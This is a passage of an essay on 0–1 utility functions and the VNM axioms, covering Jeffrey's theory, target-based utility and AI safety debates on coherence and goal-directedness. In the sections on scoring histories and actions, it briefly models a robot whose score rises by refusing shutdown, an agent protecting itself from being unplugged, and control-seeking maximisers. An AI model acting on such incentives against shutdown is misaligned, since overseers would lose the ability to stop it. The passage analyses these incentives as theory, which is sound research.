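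In another example, a patient will die within weeks unless he has an operation. The operation will either give him a long and happy life or kill him immediately. He would rather live the few weeks than die on the operating table, but he prefers the operation however small its chance of success. The VNM axioms rule out these preferences, because they imply that he would prefer the few weeks if the chance of success were small enough. Lehmann claims only that the patient's preference isn't outright irrational, not that everyone should share it.

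These examples support ignoring something small beside something much larger, but not ignoring the larger thing's probability. In Lehmann's theory, a long life can have infinite utility, and one option is better than another only if the difference between their utilities is not negligible relative to the utilities themselves. So a 60% chance of a long life is still better than a 20% chance. Under the possible rule, however, the patient would be indifferent between a surgeon with a 60% success rate and one with a 20% success rate.

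Lehmann also discusses maximin, which judges each option by its worst possible outcome, and shows that it violates independence. If the agent scores outcomes 0 or 1, maximin is the same as the certain rule, because the worst possible outcome scores 1 only when failure is impossible. Lehmann's own variant breaks ties between equally bad worst outcomes by preferring the option less likely to produce its worst outcome. With outcomes scored 0 or 1, this variant ranks lotteries by their goal probability. Adding the tie-breaker to the certain rule therefore turns it into expected 0–1 utility and removes the violations.

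### Wanting only to have had a chance

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, used an example of the possible rule to show what can happen without the continuity axiom. His agent acts to ensure that, at some point, it will have had a chance of becoming heavyweight champion of the world. It doesn't care how large the chance is or whether it wins the title. Armstrong thought this was clearly a bad way to make decisions, but that it violated only continuity. He added that the rule has no effect in the real world, where everyone already has some tiny chance of becoming champion, but that it could affect choices in simplified models.

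One commenter asked for a formal version and suspected that the example violated independence instead. The reply described an agent who can commit in advance and so makes a single decision for all time. The agent scores a lottery 1 if it gives the title a non-zero probability and 0 otherwise. The reply showed that this agent satisfies weak but not strict independence, because a mixture gets the higher of its parts' scores.

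Armstrong and the commenter can both be right, because which axioms the agent violates depends on how they are worded. He violates only continuity if the axioms are weak independence and closed continuity. He violates only independence if they are strict independence and the Archimedean axiom. He violates both if they are the "if and only if" form of independence and closed continuity.

### Are the strict and weak forms of independence equivalent?

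The person who replied also suspected that the strict and weak forms are equivalent given the other axioms, and another commenter agreed. This is true under the closed version of the continuity axiom but not under the Archimedean version.

Fishburn compares two sets of axioms that each characterise expected utility. Both require a complete and transitive ranking. Jensen (1967) adds strict independence and the Archimedean axiom, while Herstein and Milnor (1953) add closed continuity and a very weak independence condition: if L ~ M, then ½L + ½N ~ ½M + ½N. Denti remarks that the theorem is much harder to prove from this condition than from the usual independence axiom.

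Given closed continuity, weak and strict independence are equivalent. If an agent satisfies closed continuity and weak independence, applying weak independence in both directions to two lotteries between which she is indifferent gives Herstein and Milnor's condition. She therefore maximises expected utility, which implies strict independence. Conversely, closed continuity implies the Archimedean axiom, so an agent who satisfies closed continuity and strict independence satisfies Jensen's axioms. She therefore maximises expected utility, which implies weak independence.

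By Jensen's result, strict independence still implies weak independence when the Archimedean axiom holds. The converse is false, because Armstrong's agent has a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies weak independence and the Archimedean axiom but violates strict independence. The same agent is also a counterexample if solvability replaces the Archimedean axiom.

Fishburn observes that Herstein and Milnor's stronger continuity axiom compensates for their weaker independence axiom. The weaker axiom from each set, Herstein and Milnor's independence and Jensen's continuity, are together not enough to derive expected utility, because both the possible rule and the certain rule satisfy them. Uyanik and Khan say that, for complete and transitive rankings, independence makes their Archimedean axiom equivalent to the standard one. This requires more than weak independence, because the possible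 rule satisfies weak independence and the standard Archimedean axiom but not Uyanik and Khan's.

Fishburn gives another equivalent set of axioms, consisting of solvability, Herstein and Milnor's independence condition, and an axiom he calls convexity. The possible and certain rules satisfy the first two, so they must violate convexity. One part of convexity requires that if L ≻ M and L ≽ N, then L is strictly better than any mixture of M and N with both weights above 0. If L and N are both a sure Friday and M is a sure Saturday, then a sure Friday must be strictly better than any gamble between Friday and Saturday, but the possible rule ranks them equally. Another part requires the gamble to be strictly better than a sure Saturday, but the certain rule ranks those two equally.

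## Does the answer depend on what counts as a world state?

Yes, because "state of the world" can mean several things. In the first step of the four-step argument, each state gets a score of 1 if it meets the agent's goal and 0 if it does not. If a state determines everything the agent cares about, these scores are compatible with the VNM axioms. If a state is only the condition of the world at one moment, it often doesn't determine whether the goal is met, and scoring it 0 or 1 is usually a mistake.

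### Complete outcomes and snapshots

A state that specifies everything the agent cares about is an outcome, so the argument fails at its third step, as the second section showed.

Decision theorists often use "state of the world" differently, to mean a fact that the agent is uncertain about and cannot choose. In the umbrella example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the states are "it rains" and "it does not rain", and the walker assigns values to outcomes such as "wet" and "free, dry". If her only goal is to stay dry, she can't give "it rains" a score, because she stays dry in the rain if she has an umbrella and gets wet if she doesn't. The first step of the argument makes sense here only if the scores apply to outcomes instead of states, and outcomes can have scores of 0 and 1.

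In discussions of AI, a state is often a snapshot, the condition of the world at one moment. Suppose it is Thursday night and the recipient, who wants her parcel by Friday, scores three snapshots by whether delivery in time is more likely than not:

| Where the parcel is on Thursday night | Chance of delivery by Friday | Score |
|---|---|---|
| On the van | 0.9 | 1 |
| At the local depot | 0.6 | 1 |
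| In the wrong city | 0.2 | 0 |

She could have sent the parcel through either of two sorting centres. One always gets parcels to the local depot by Thursday night. The other gets nine in ten onto the van and sends one in ten to the wrong city. Their average scores are 1 and 0.9, so she would have chosen the first. But her chance of getting the parcel by Friday would have been 0.6 with the first and 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83 with the second.

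She cares about delivery, so a parcel at the depot is a lottery with a 60% chance of success, yet she scores it the same as a parcel already in her hands. She is following the threshold rule from the previous section with the threshold at one half, and that rule violates independence. Her choice would be consistent with the axioms if she cared about Thursday night's snapshot for its own sake, since she maximises the expectation of a function on snapshots.

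The four-step argument is strongest when a world state is a snapshot. A snapshot that gives the goal a chance strictly between 0 and 1 is a mixture of success and failure, so the axioms place its utility strictly between 0 and 1. The argument fails only if every possible snapshot already guarantees the goal or rules it out, as a snapshot at midnight on Friday might. Even when the argument succeeds, its conclusion applies only to snapshots. The final outcomes can still score 0 or 1, and the value of each snapshot is then the chance that the goal follows from it.

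Some goals cannot be scored even from the last snapshot. Suppose a runner wants to run every day for a year. A year in which she missed a day in March could leave the world in the same condition on 31 December as a year in which she ran every day. Only one of these years meets her goal, so no score for the final snapshot is right for both. (If the laws of physics are reversible, a complete description of every particle might still determine what happened in March, but a description on a human scale would not.) Her utility function has to apply to the history, the whole sequence of states and actions.

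### Writing the chance into the outcome

In the previous section, Stuart Armstrong's agent wanted only to have had a chance of becoming heavyweight champion, and this preference violated strict independence. Describing the outcomes in more detail can let an ordinary 0–1 utility function represent nearly the same wish.

Suppose each outcome records whether the agent had a chance on the day of the title fight. "Won" and "had a chance but lost" score 1, and "had no chance" scores 0. A coin toss that puts the agent in the fight on heads and leaves it out on tails now has an expected utility of ½. The toss is worse than a guaranteed place in the fight and better than no place, as strict independence requires. Under Armstrong's rule, the toss was as good as a guaranteed place.

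The timing matters because Armstrong's agent wanted to have had a chance at some point, and before the toss it already has one. If outcomes record whether the agent *ever* had a chance, the outcome on tails must record that it did. So no lottery can give "had a chance" on heads and "never had a chance" on tails, because the lottery would itself be a chance at the title. But the VNM axioms apply to every lottery over the outcomes, including this contradictory one.

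*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes the same difficulty with an example from the economist Mark Machina. A mother has one treat and two children, Abbie and Ben. She would rather toss a coin for it than give it directly to either child, because the toss is fair. If the outcomes are just "Abbie gets it" and "Ben gets it", she ranks a mixture above both of its parts, which the axioms forbid. Adding the method of allocation to the outcomes removes the conflict. But then "Abbie gets it without a toss" and "Ben gets it without a toss" can't be prizes in a lottery, since a lottery allocates the treat by chance.

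A mother who cared only about fairness could have a utility function that assigns 1 if a coin decides which child gets a treat and 0 otherwise. (In the book's version she also prefers giving the treat to Ben over giving it to Abbie, which requires a third value.) This function describes her choices among the three things she can do. But she cannot have preferences over all lotteries between outcomes that include whether a coin decided, because some of those lotteries are impossible. The book concludes that either completeness or most of the other axioms become highly implausible once agents may care about anything at all. It considers this a real loss, because it removes a popular way of defining utility and a popular argument for maximising expected utility.

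### Propositions instead of lotteries

Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey developed a theory in the 1960s that avoids impossible lotteries. In their theory, an agent has preferences over propositions, such as "the parcel comes on Friday" or "the parcel comes on Friday or Saturday". A proposition that leaves something open takes the place of a lottery, and the probabilities are the agent's degrees of belief, or credences. "Abbie gets the treat without a toss or Ben gets it without a toss" is a consistent proposition, although no lottery corresponds to it.

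*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the main principle in the following form. Let S₁, …, Sₙ be propositions of which exactly one must be true. Then for any proposition A,

U(A) = U(A and S₁) · Cr(S₁/A) + … + U(A and Sₙ) · Cr(Sₙ/A),

where Cr(S/A) is the agent's credence in S given A. Now suppose that every world that meets the goal scores 1 and every other world scores 0, and let G also stand for the proposition that the agent meets its goal. Since either G or not-G must be true,

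U(A) = 1 · Cr(G/A) + 0 · Cr(not-G/A) = Cr(G/A).

The value of a proposition is the probability of the goal given that proposition. If the recipient has chosen the ordinary service, her credences are 0.1 for Thursday, 0.4 for Friday, 0.3 for Saturday and 0.2 for never. The proposition "the parcel does not come on Thursday" then has a value of 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. With the express service, the same proposition has a value of 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, because she considers Friday much more likely than Saturday or no delivery.

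The four possibilities allow fifteen consistent propositions, from "Thursday" to "Thursday, Friday, Saturday or never". With the ordinary service, three of them guarantee success and have value 1, and three guarantee failure and have value 0. The other nine all have different values, from 1/6 for "Thursday, Saturday or never" to 5/7 for "Thursday, Friday or never".

In Jeffrey's theory, a utility function assigns a number to every proposition, not just to complete worlds. These numbers can't all be 0 or 1 unless the agent is already certain whether it will meet its goal, for much the same reason that lotteries can't all score 0 or 1. If A and B cannot both be true, and the agent gives each some credence, the value of "A or B" is a weighted average of their values. So if A scores 1 and B scores 0, "A or B" scores strictly between 0 and 1.

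*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* notes that Bolker and Jeffrey's axioms don't determine a unique representation unless the agent's utilities are unbounded. A 0–1 goal shows how this can happen. If we triple the recipient's credences in Thursday and Friday, then rescale all four to sum to 1, they become 0.15, 0.6, 0.15 and 0.1. This triples the odds of success given each of the nine intermediate propositions and leaves the probability of success given each of the other six at 0 or 1, so all fifteen stay in the same order. But her credence that the parcel will arrive in time has risen from 0.5 to 0.75, so we can't work out which credence she has from her ranking of propositions. This ambiguity doesn't arise in the VNM theorem, because the probabilities in the lotteries are given.

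### Demski's case against utility on worlds

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) that utility need not be a function on worlds. He opposes a view he calls "reductive utility", which assumes that the agent's beliefs are about possible physical configurations of the universe, that its utility function gives each configuration a number, and that a computer program could calculate that number to any desired accuracy.

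On this view, an agent that wants a parcel needs a utility function that can identify parcels from a description of particles. Demski prefers to start from things the agent can think about, so that tables and chairs have the same standing as quarks.

His main objection to the third assumption uses a goal with exactly two values. An agent gets a utility of 10 if it ever presses a certain button and −10 if it never does. Adding 10 and dividing by 20 turns this into a 0–1 utility. We can write each possible world as an endless string of digits, with a 1 on the day the agent presses the button and a 0 on every other day.

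No program can calculate this utility for every string. If one could, then given the string of all zeros, it would have to stop after reading some finite number of digits, say the first thousand, and return 0. But it would then also return 0 for a string whose first 1 is its 1,001st digit, where the correct answer is 1.

A deadline removes the problem, because a program can check "Press the button within 100 days" by reading at most 100 digits. Every computable 0–1 utility on these strings has a deadline in the sense that some fixed number of digits is always enough for the program to return its answer. Otherwise, there would be arbitrarily long beginnings after which the program still needed more digits. We could then build an endless string for which the program never returns an answer, by choosing one digit at a time so that infinitely many of those beginnings start with the digits chosen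 so far.

The goal without a deadline still satisfies the VNM axioms, because they restrict how the agent ranks lotteries and don't require a program to be able to score every world.

Demski's alternative is the Bolker–Jeffrey theory, in which a world would be an event so specific that it leaves nothing open. The theory's axioms exclude such events by assuming that every event can be divided further. The parcel example, with its four possibilities, therefore obeys Jeffrey's formula but not the full axioms. The theory can still express a two-valued goal without worlds to score, because "the agent presses the button at some point" is an event, and the value of any other event is the probability of pressing given that event.

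The agent can calculate this probability as it goes along. Suppose it starts with a credence of ½ that it will never press the button, ¼ that it will press on the first day, ⅛ on the second, and so on. Its credence that it will ever press starts at ½ and falls to ⅓ after one day without pressing, ⅕ after two and 1/9 after three. These numbers are easy to compute, even though the utility of a complete world is not. Since pressing the button now has a value of 1, the agent presses it immediately.

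A reviewer whose comments are posted with Demski's essay accepts that defining utility on microscopic physics is a problem, because the agent would have to redefine its goal whenever its theory of physics improved. But the reviewer thinks the Bolker–Jeffrey theory offers only a hint of a solution, since Demski does not specify the language of the propositions or how the agent revises their values. The reviewer also doubts that we need uncomputable utility functions.

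Another reason for caution about such goals is that they may leave the agent with no best plan. Suppose the button works only once, and pressing it on day n succeeds with probability n/(n+1), so the chance is ½ on the first day, ⅔ on the second and ¾ on the third. Waiting one more day always improves the chance, but waiting forever guarantees failure. The VNM axioms allow this because they require the agent to rank its options but don't require any option to be best.

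Demski acknowledges a related risk in the version he favours, which is based on logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them. Such an agent could put off pressing the button forever when waiting has some benefit, because it can consistently keep believing that it will press the button later.

His case is therefore an objection to requiring that the final values belong to complete physical worlds and that a program be able to calculate them, not to having only two final values.

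### Scoring whole histories

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used a utility function over histories to argue that the VNM theorem does not show that an advanced AI will be goal-directed. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes a goal-directed system as one that consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Shah starts by observing, as Grace notes others had before him, that any behaviour maximises some utility function. Grace gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground, whose utility function returns 1 if it does exactly that.

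A policy is a rule that gives the agent an action for every possible history so far. For any policy, a utility function can assign 1 to each complete history in which every action is the one the policy gives at that point, and 0 to all others. The policy is then optimal in every environment.

Following the policy in a predictable environment leads to a single history, which scores 1. In a random environment, the policy specifies an action for whatever happens, so an agent that follows it always produces a history that scores 1. Its expected utility is therefore 1, and no policy can do better.

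Any other policy has lower expected utility unless it differs from the original only at points that the agent reaches with probability 0. Suppose a policy first departs from the original at a point that the agent reaches with probability q. The agent gets 0 whenever it reaches that point, so its expected utility is at most 1 − q.

Suppose a robot watches a lamp for three seconds. Each second, the lamp is red or green with equal probability, and the robot turns left or right. One policy is to turn left on red and right on green. There are 8 possible sequences of colours and 8 possible sequences of turns, which make 64 histories. The 8 histories that match the policy have utility 1, and the other 56 have utility 0. A robot that follows the policy always produces a matching history, so its expected utility is 1. A robot that always turns left produces one only if the lamp is red all three times,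 so its expected utility is ⅛.

If the policy is random, a history should score 1 when the policy might have chosen every action in it. The policy is still optimal, but it is no longer the only optimal one. A robot that ignores the lamp and turns left or right at random has an expected utility of 1, and so does one that always turns left, since left is always permitted.

Shah's original version gives a score of 1 for every step at which the action matches the policy, and adds up the scores. This works when the process never ends, but if it can end, departing from the policy may give a higher total. Suppose the policy is to switch the robot off at the third step. A robot that follows the policy scores 3. A robot that refuses at the third step and then matches the policy for ten more steps scores 2 + 10 = 12. Scoring the whole history 0 if it contains any departure removes this incentive and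 ensures that the utility takes only the values 0 and 1.

The VNM axioms still rule out some preferences under this construction. The construction shows that every pattern of *behaviour* is optimal for some utility function, but the axioms restrict preferences over all lotteries, most of which the agent will never face. An agent that ranks lotteries over histories in just two grades still violates the axioms. Observers can't detect that violation from behaviour alone, because they see only what the agent chose, not how it would have ranked everything else.

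*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* makes a similar point about people. For any behaviour, we can imagine a basic desire to behave in just that way. According to the book, this is not fatal to expected-utility theory, because we usually know something about what people believe and want. For example, we can safely assume that players at a world chess championship want to win and can see where the pieces are. Given these assumptions, their moves can conflict with the theory.

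### Should utility depend only on world states?

One reply to Shah is that the argument for the VNM axioms was never meant to cover utilities over histories. If the victim of the money pump in the first section cares only about what he has at the end, he is three pence worse off. If he cares about histories, he may enjoy swapping things in a circle, and a utility of 1 for that history makes his choices optimal. So a defender of the argument can insist that utility depend only on the state of the world.

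This restriction blocks the construction in some cases. Suppose that turning left and turning right leave the lamp robot and its surroundings in the same state. Then a utility on states gives both turns the same value, so it cannot make "left on red, right on green" better than every other policy. But the policy can still tie for best. If the robot is indifferent between all states, its utility is constant and every policy is optimal. The reply therefore constrains behaviour only if it also rules out too much indifference.

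Shah answers that the restriction is an extra assumption about what the agent cares about, since the VNM theorem applies to any set of outcomes, whether they are snapshots or histories. He also doubts that the restriction is enough unless each state is described coarsely. A detailed snapshot would include the robot's memory and the wear on its motors, so a utility function on snapshots could still reward having turned left. The restriction would also exclude some ordinary wishes, such as the runner's goal.

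Shah accepts that advanced AI systems may care about results. He thinks people are likely to build goal-directed systems because they want things done. But he argues that this conclusion depends on facts about people and how they build AI, which the VNM theorem doesn't provide.

Training could be one source of them. If developers reward a system for later results, a system that loses resources through circular trades will score badly, and training will tend to remove the preference for such trades. This is a reason to expect certain utility functions from a certain kind of training, but it doesn't contradict Shah's claim about the theorem.

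The missing assumption could also be a rule about which histories count as different outcomes. For example, we could group together histories that no training process would ever distinguish, and require all histories in a group to have the same utility. If training never distinguishes one random sequence of twitches from another, then under this rule no utility function can favour the exact sequence that a creature happened to produce. The claim that an agent maximises expected utility would then rule out some behaviour, but only because of the grouping, which has to be justified with evidence about training.

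*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces Shah's argument to two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. It calls the argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between VNM coherence and goals. Grace likewise argues against Shah that coherence arguments still imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour. Such a force is compatible with the construction, which shows only that coherence does not guarantee goal-directedness.

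### Scoring actions instead of results

Utilities that depend on actions also provide a counterexample to the last step of a common argument about AI. The argument is that a useful system will not let others exploit it, so it will satisfy the VNM axioms and maximise expected utility. The last step is that such a system will seek control of the world, because more resources always make it likelier to get what it wants.

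An automated trader could be judged against a reference program that always picks the most profitable trade. A history has utility 1 if, at every step, the trader copies the program's choice when that choice is legal and makes no trade when it is not. Every other history has utility 0. A trader that follows this rule maximises expected utility, and it can compete with the reference program wherever the most profitable trade is legal. It has no reason to break the law for a larger profit, because one illegal trade would reduce its utility to 0. It also has no reason to acquire resources as a safeguard, because following the rule achieves its goal with probability 1 whatever the market does.

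Whether events outside an agent's control can make it fail depends on its exact goal, even if its utility over histories takes only the values 0 and 1. A robot that wants to have twitched at noon every day for ten years can fail if it breaks down or if someone unplugs it, so it has a reason to protect itself. A robot whose goal is only that every action it takes should follow a twitching rule does not fail when it breaks down, because it then takes no more actions.

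The trader also takes on the goals of the program it copies, so it will buy up its competitors if that is the most profitable legal move. The counterexample therefore shows that maximising expected utility does not by itself imply seeking control, but it doesn't show that every action-based utility is safe.

A 0–1 score for the whole history also makes the trader indifferent between stopping, carrying on as before and committing further crimes after a single wrong trade, because every continuation then scores 0. Paul W suggests multiplying a 0–1 utility for the goal by something like exp(−bad actions). Each bad action then reduces the score without removing the reason to avoid the next one, provided the agent can still reach its goal. But the product takes many values between 0 and 1, so it is no longer a 0–1 utility.

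The existence of a suitable utility function also does not show that developers can train a system to have it. Results are often easier to grade than actions. A trading firm knows its profit every day, but a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. Developers could first train an unconstrained trader and then train a second system to imitate its acceptable choices. This would need two training runs, and the unconstrained trader might cause harm before the second system was ready.

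## Which preferences can a 0–1 utility express?

If an agent satisfies the VNM axioms, a 0–1 utility can express its preferences exactly when the agent ranks the sure outcomes at no more than two levels. Someone who prefers Thursday to Friday and Friday to never therefore needs a third value. But if each outcome also includes a suitable random number, two values are enough to reproduce any bounded utility function.

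### The two-class condition

An agent with a 0–1 utility is indifferent between any two certain outcomes with the same utility, because their expected utilities are equal. Since utility takes only two values, the outcomes fall into at most two indifference classes.

Conversely, suppose an agent satisfies the axioms and sorts the sure outcomes into at most two classes. By the VNM theorem, the agent has a utility function v. This function gives every outcome in a class the same number. If there are two classes, v takes exactly two values, which we can rescale to 1 and 0 as in the first section. If there is only one class, v is constant, and subtracting that constant gives every outcome 0.

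The proof needs the axioms as well as the two classes. An agent that follows the certain rule gives a lottery a score of 1 only if the lottery guarantees success. This agent also sorts the sure outcomes into two classes, but it has no VNM utility.

If an agent satisfies the axioms, the two classes determine how it ranks all lotteries. With four outcomes there are 16 goal sets, but the empty set and the full set give the same preferences, so a 0–1 utility can express only 15 rankings. With three classes, the middle one can have any utility strictly between 0 and 1, so agents who agree on the order of the outcomes can still disagree about which risks to take.

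### Three ranked outcomes

Suppose the only outcomes are Thursday, Friday and never, and a recipient strictly prefers them in that order. If Thursday has utility 1 and never has utility 0, Friday must have a utility p strictly between 0 and 1, because a utility function has to preserve strict preferences between sure outcomes. Rescaling can't reduce the three values to two, because every other function that represents her preferences has the values α + β, αp + β and β for some positive α, and these are all different.

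Suppose p is 0.9, as in the first section. If we round Friday up to 1, the utility function ranks a sure Friday above a gamble with a 95% chance of Thursday and a 5% chance of never, although she prefers the gamble. If we round Friday down to 0, the function ranks a 1% chance of Thursday above a sure Friday.

*Remarks on Utility in Repeated Bets* (Megiddo, 2023) describes a person choosing between $400 for sure and an even chance of $1000 or nothing. If $1000 has utility 1 and nothing has utility 0, the axioms give $400 some utility α strictly between 0 and 1, and the person takes the $400 if α is above ½. Someone with α = 0.6 takes the $400 but would gamble if the chance of $1000 were 0.8. No 0–1 utility produces both choices, since it makes $400 either as good as $1000 or as bad as nothing.

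### Uncertain targets

As in the second section, we can treat the recipient with p = 0.9 as if she had an unknown deadline, here with a 90% chance that it is Friday and a 10% chance that it is Thursday. If an outcome records both the arrival and the deadline, it needs only two scores:

| | Deadline Friday (0.9) | Deadline Thursday (0.1) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives Thursday | 1 | 1 | 1 |
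| Arrives Friday | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Never arrives | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average scores are her original utilities, provided that the deadline is independent of when the parcel comes.

Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility Without Utility*, prove a general version of this result for the VNM theorem. Let u be a utility function for money that is bounded, never decreases and has no jump immediately to the right of any amount. Rescale it to run from 0 to 1. It then has the properties of a cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability that a random quantity is at most x. So there is a random target T, independent of the lotteries, for which

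P(T ≤ x) = u(x).

If a lottery L pays a random amount X, the probability that X reaches the target is

P(T ≤ X) = Σ L(x)P(T ≤ x) = Σ L(x)u(x),

which is the expected utility of L. (The sum becomes an integral if there is a continuum of amounts.)

Suppose that £x, for amounts from £0 to £100, gives the agent a probability u(x) = √(x/100) of reaching the target. A sure £25 then gives a probability of √0.25 = 0.5. An even chance of £0 or £100 gives 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The agent is therefore indifferent between the two, although the gamble pays £50 on average.

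This agent would usually be called risk-averse because each extra pound adds less utility than the one before. In terms of targets, this means that low targets are more likely than high ones. Half of the probability lies at or below £25, so the first £25 raises the agent's chance of meeting the target as much as the next £75 does. Castagnoli and Li Calzi call this benchmark pessimistic and compare it to a belief in Murphy's law. Bordley and LiCalzi call it a conservative assessment of the target.

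Bordley and LiCalzi also consider a target that is most likely to lie near what the person already has. The utility function is then S-shaped, so the person avoids risk when the possible results are gains and seeks it when they are losses. Psychologists have often observed this pattern.

### Building a target from one random number

The target can be a random utility level instead of an amount of money. Let u be any utility function with values from 0 to 1, and let θ be a random number that is independent of the lottery and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. We describe each outcome as a pair (x, θ) and score it 1 if θ ≤ u(x) and 0 otherwise. The probability that θ ≤ u(x) is u(x), so a lottery L has an expected score of Σ L(x)u(x), which is its expected utility under u.

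This works for jobs or holidays as well as for money, because we compare θ with an outcome's utility rather than with the outcome itself. For the square-root utility, the rule θ ≤ √(x/100) is the same as 100θ² ≤ x, so 100θ² is the target in pounds. Bordley and LiCalzi likewise construct their target from a uniform distribution on [0, 1].

Computer scientists have used the same idea to make decisions with programs that calculate only probabilities. Cooper's *A Method for Using Belief Networks as Influence Diagrams* (1988) replaces the value of each result with a true/false variable. The probability that the variable is true is the original value, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In Cooper's example, one action is worth 4 if a hidden condition holds and −1 if it doesn't, while another is worth −3 if it holds and 7 if it doesn't. Adding 3 and dividing by 10 turns these values into 0.7, 0.2, 0 and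 1. Given the evidence, the condition is about 62% likely to hold, so the variable is true with probability 0.51 under the first action and 0.38 under the second. The first action is therefore better. Reversing the rescaling gives its expected value, 10 × 0.51 − 3 = 2.1.

Shachter and Peot (1992), in *Decision Making Using Probabilistic Inference Methods*, call the variable's two values 0 and 1. Their program gives every action the same initial probability, then computes which action is most probable given that the variable is 1. By Bayes' rule, this is the action with the highest expected utility. In Cooper's example, the first action has a probability of about 57% given that the variable is 1.

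Economists have used the construction in experiments with people. *Controlling Preferences for Lotteries on Units of Experimental Exchange* (Berg, Daley and colleagues, 1986) introduced a reward scheme that lets an experimenter decide in advance how subjects should rank lotteries. In such experiments, subjects earn points, and x points give them a chance u(x) of winning a fixed prize. The only final outcomes are winning and not winning, so the two-class condition applies. A subject who satisfies the axioms and wants the prize should maximise her chance of winning it, however cautious she is about money. She should therefore act as if u were her utility for points. If the chance is proportional to the points, she should be risk neutral, considering only the average number of points.

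Subjects paid in lottery tickets often do not act as if they were risk neutral. Kirchkamp, Oechssler and Sofianos (2021) tested such a scheme in *The binary lottery procedure does not induce risk neutrality* and found that, depending on the task, fewer than half of the participants acted as if they were risk neutral. In *Money does Not Induce Risk Neutral Behavior*, Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink found larger departures from risk neutrality when subjects were paid in lottery tickets than in money.

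Other results are more favourable. *Inducing Risk Neutral Preferences with Binary Lotteries* reports a statistically significant shift towards risk neutrality, though many subjects may still not have been risk neutral. In *On the Performance of the Lottery Procedure for Controlling Risk Preferences*, Berg, Rietz and Dickhaut found that subjects whose scheme rewarded risk-taking nearly always chose the riskier gamble. These experiments test whether people follow the axioms and care only about the prize, so the mathematical equivalence doesn't depend on their results.

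### Limits of the construction

**The utility must be bounded.** Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so we can rescale u into a probability only if it has an upper and a lower limit. It always does with finitely many outcomes, but √x has no upper limit if x can be any amount of money. If amounts stop at £100, the rescaled utility is √x/10, and a sure £25 reaches the target with probability 0.5. If they stop at £10,000, the rescaled utility is √x/100, and the probability falls to 0.05. Raising the limit doesn't change the order of lotteries that pay at most £100, but the probability for £25 approaches 0 as the limit grows, so no single target works for every amount.

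Castagnoli and Li Calzi reply that any realistic set of prizes is bounded. They also point out that an unbounded utility gives some lotteries infinite expected utility, and argue that an agent with such a utility cannot have complete preferences over all lotteries.

**The target must be independent of the lottery.** Suppose a saver needs £80 if prices rise and £40 if they don't, and each is equally likely. Fund A pays exactly what the saver needs in each case. Fund B pays £40 if prices rise and £80 if they don't. Both funds offer an even chance of £40 or £80, so any utility function for money gives them the same expected utility. But A always reaches the target, and B reaches it only if prices don't rise. If the target were independent of the funds, each would reach it with probability 0.75.

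*Relations Between Stochastic Orderings and generalized Stochastic Precedence* (2013) describes the target approach as more general than expected utility for this reason. A 0–1 utility can still describe the saver if each outcome records both the payment and the target. Fund A then always succeeds, while B succeeds or fails with equal probability. But when the payment and the target are not independent, we cannot recover her choices from a utility function for money alone. Bordley and LiCalzi suggest that stating both in constant prices can sometimes restore independence.

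Castagnoli and Li Calzi also consider targets that change with the lottery a person is evaluating. A person with such targets may violate the independence axiom. In the Allais urn from the first section, suppose a player aims for £1200 when she evaluates A or B and for £1000 when she evaluates C or D. She prefers B to A, because B gives her a 19% chance of success and A gives her none. She also prefers C to D, because C gives her a 100% chance of success and D gives her 99%. No fixed goal set can produce this popular combination of preferences.

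In this example, the target falls when the lotteries improve, as Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest. Bordley and LiCalzi say instead that people raise their expectations when they have a promising option. Unless we know how the target moves, this kind of explanation can fit too many choices to be very informative.

**The larger outcomes may involve preferences that the agent doesn't have.** The recipient in the table strictly prefers "arrives Friday, deadline Friday" to "arrives Friday, deadline Thursday". This is reasonable if she has a deadline. But if she just likes her parcel to come sooner, the deadline is invented and she has no reason to care which day it falls on. The VNM axioms on the larger outcomes also cover lotteries in which the deadline depends on the delivery, and the invented 0–1 utility can rank these differently than she does.

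The difference can affect what an agent will pay for information. With the square-root utility, a sure £25 and an even chance of £0 or £100 each reach the target with probability 0.5. Suppose the agent can learn the target before choosing between them. If the target is at most £25, which has probability 0.5, she takes the £25 and succeeds. If it is higher, she gambles and succeeds half the time. Her chance of success is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, the same as a sure £56.25 would give her without the information. So she should be willing to pay for the information. Someone who has a square-root utility for money but no target should pay nothing for it.

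### Do people really have targets?

Bordley and LiCalzi claim that choices cannot reveal whether someone who satisfies Savage's axioms is maximising expected utility or the probability of reaching an uncertain target. This is right if the target is independent of every option, as it is in their proof, but the person's response to an offer to reveal the target would show which they are maximising. One of their examples is a firm that doesn't know its customers' requirements. Such a firm has a real target and will pay for market research.

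They argue that the language of targets has practical advantages even though the mathematics is the same. The construction in the first section already measures the utility of an outcome by a probability, and a target lets us read it as the probability that the outcome is good enough. People then need to understand only probabilities, and can describe a target by drawing a curve that shows which amounts are most likely to be required. *Elicitation in Target-Oriented Utility* adds that a target is often easy to identify when it comes from the status quo or from an outcome that the person wants or wants to avoid.

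Targets can also help a group separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. Members of a university department may all want it to be excellent but disagree about how many publications that requires, or each may want to promote his own reputation. Bordley and LiCalzi note that the members' utility functions look the same in both cases unless someone labels them.

Abbas and Matheson prefer to keep beliefs about events separate from preferences over results. On their view, a utility of 0.9 for Friday describes which gamble the recipient considers as good as Friday, not her belief about a deadline. If she has no deadline in mind, we can find its probabilities only by asking her about such gambles, so the target adds nothing to the measurement. Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest that the target could be an unknown minimum, the value of walking away from the choice, or the prize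 that someone in the agent's position could fairly expect. They find none of these readings completely convincing, though they consider them more illuminating than the usual intuitions about utility.

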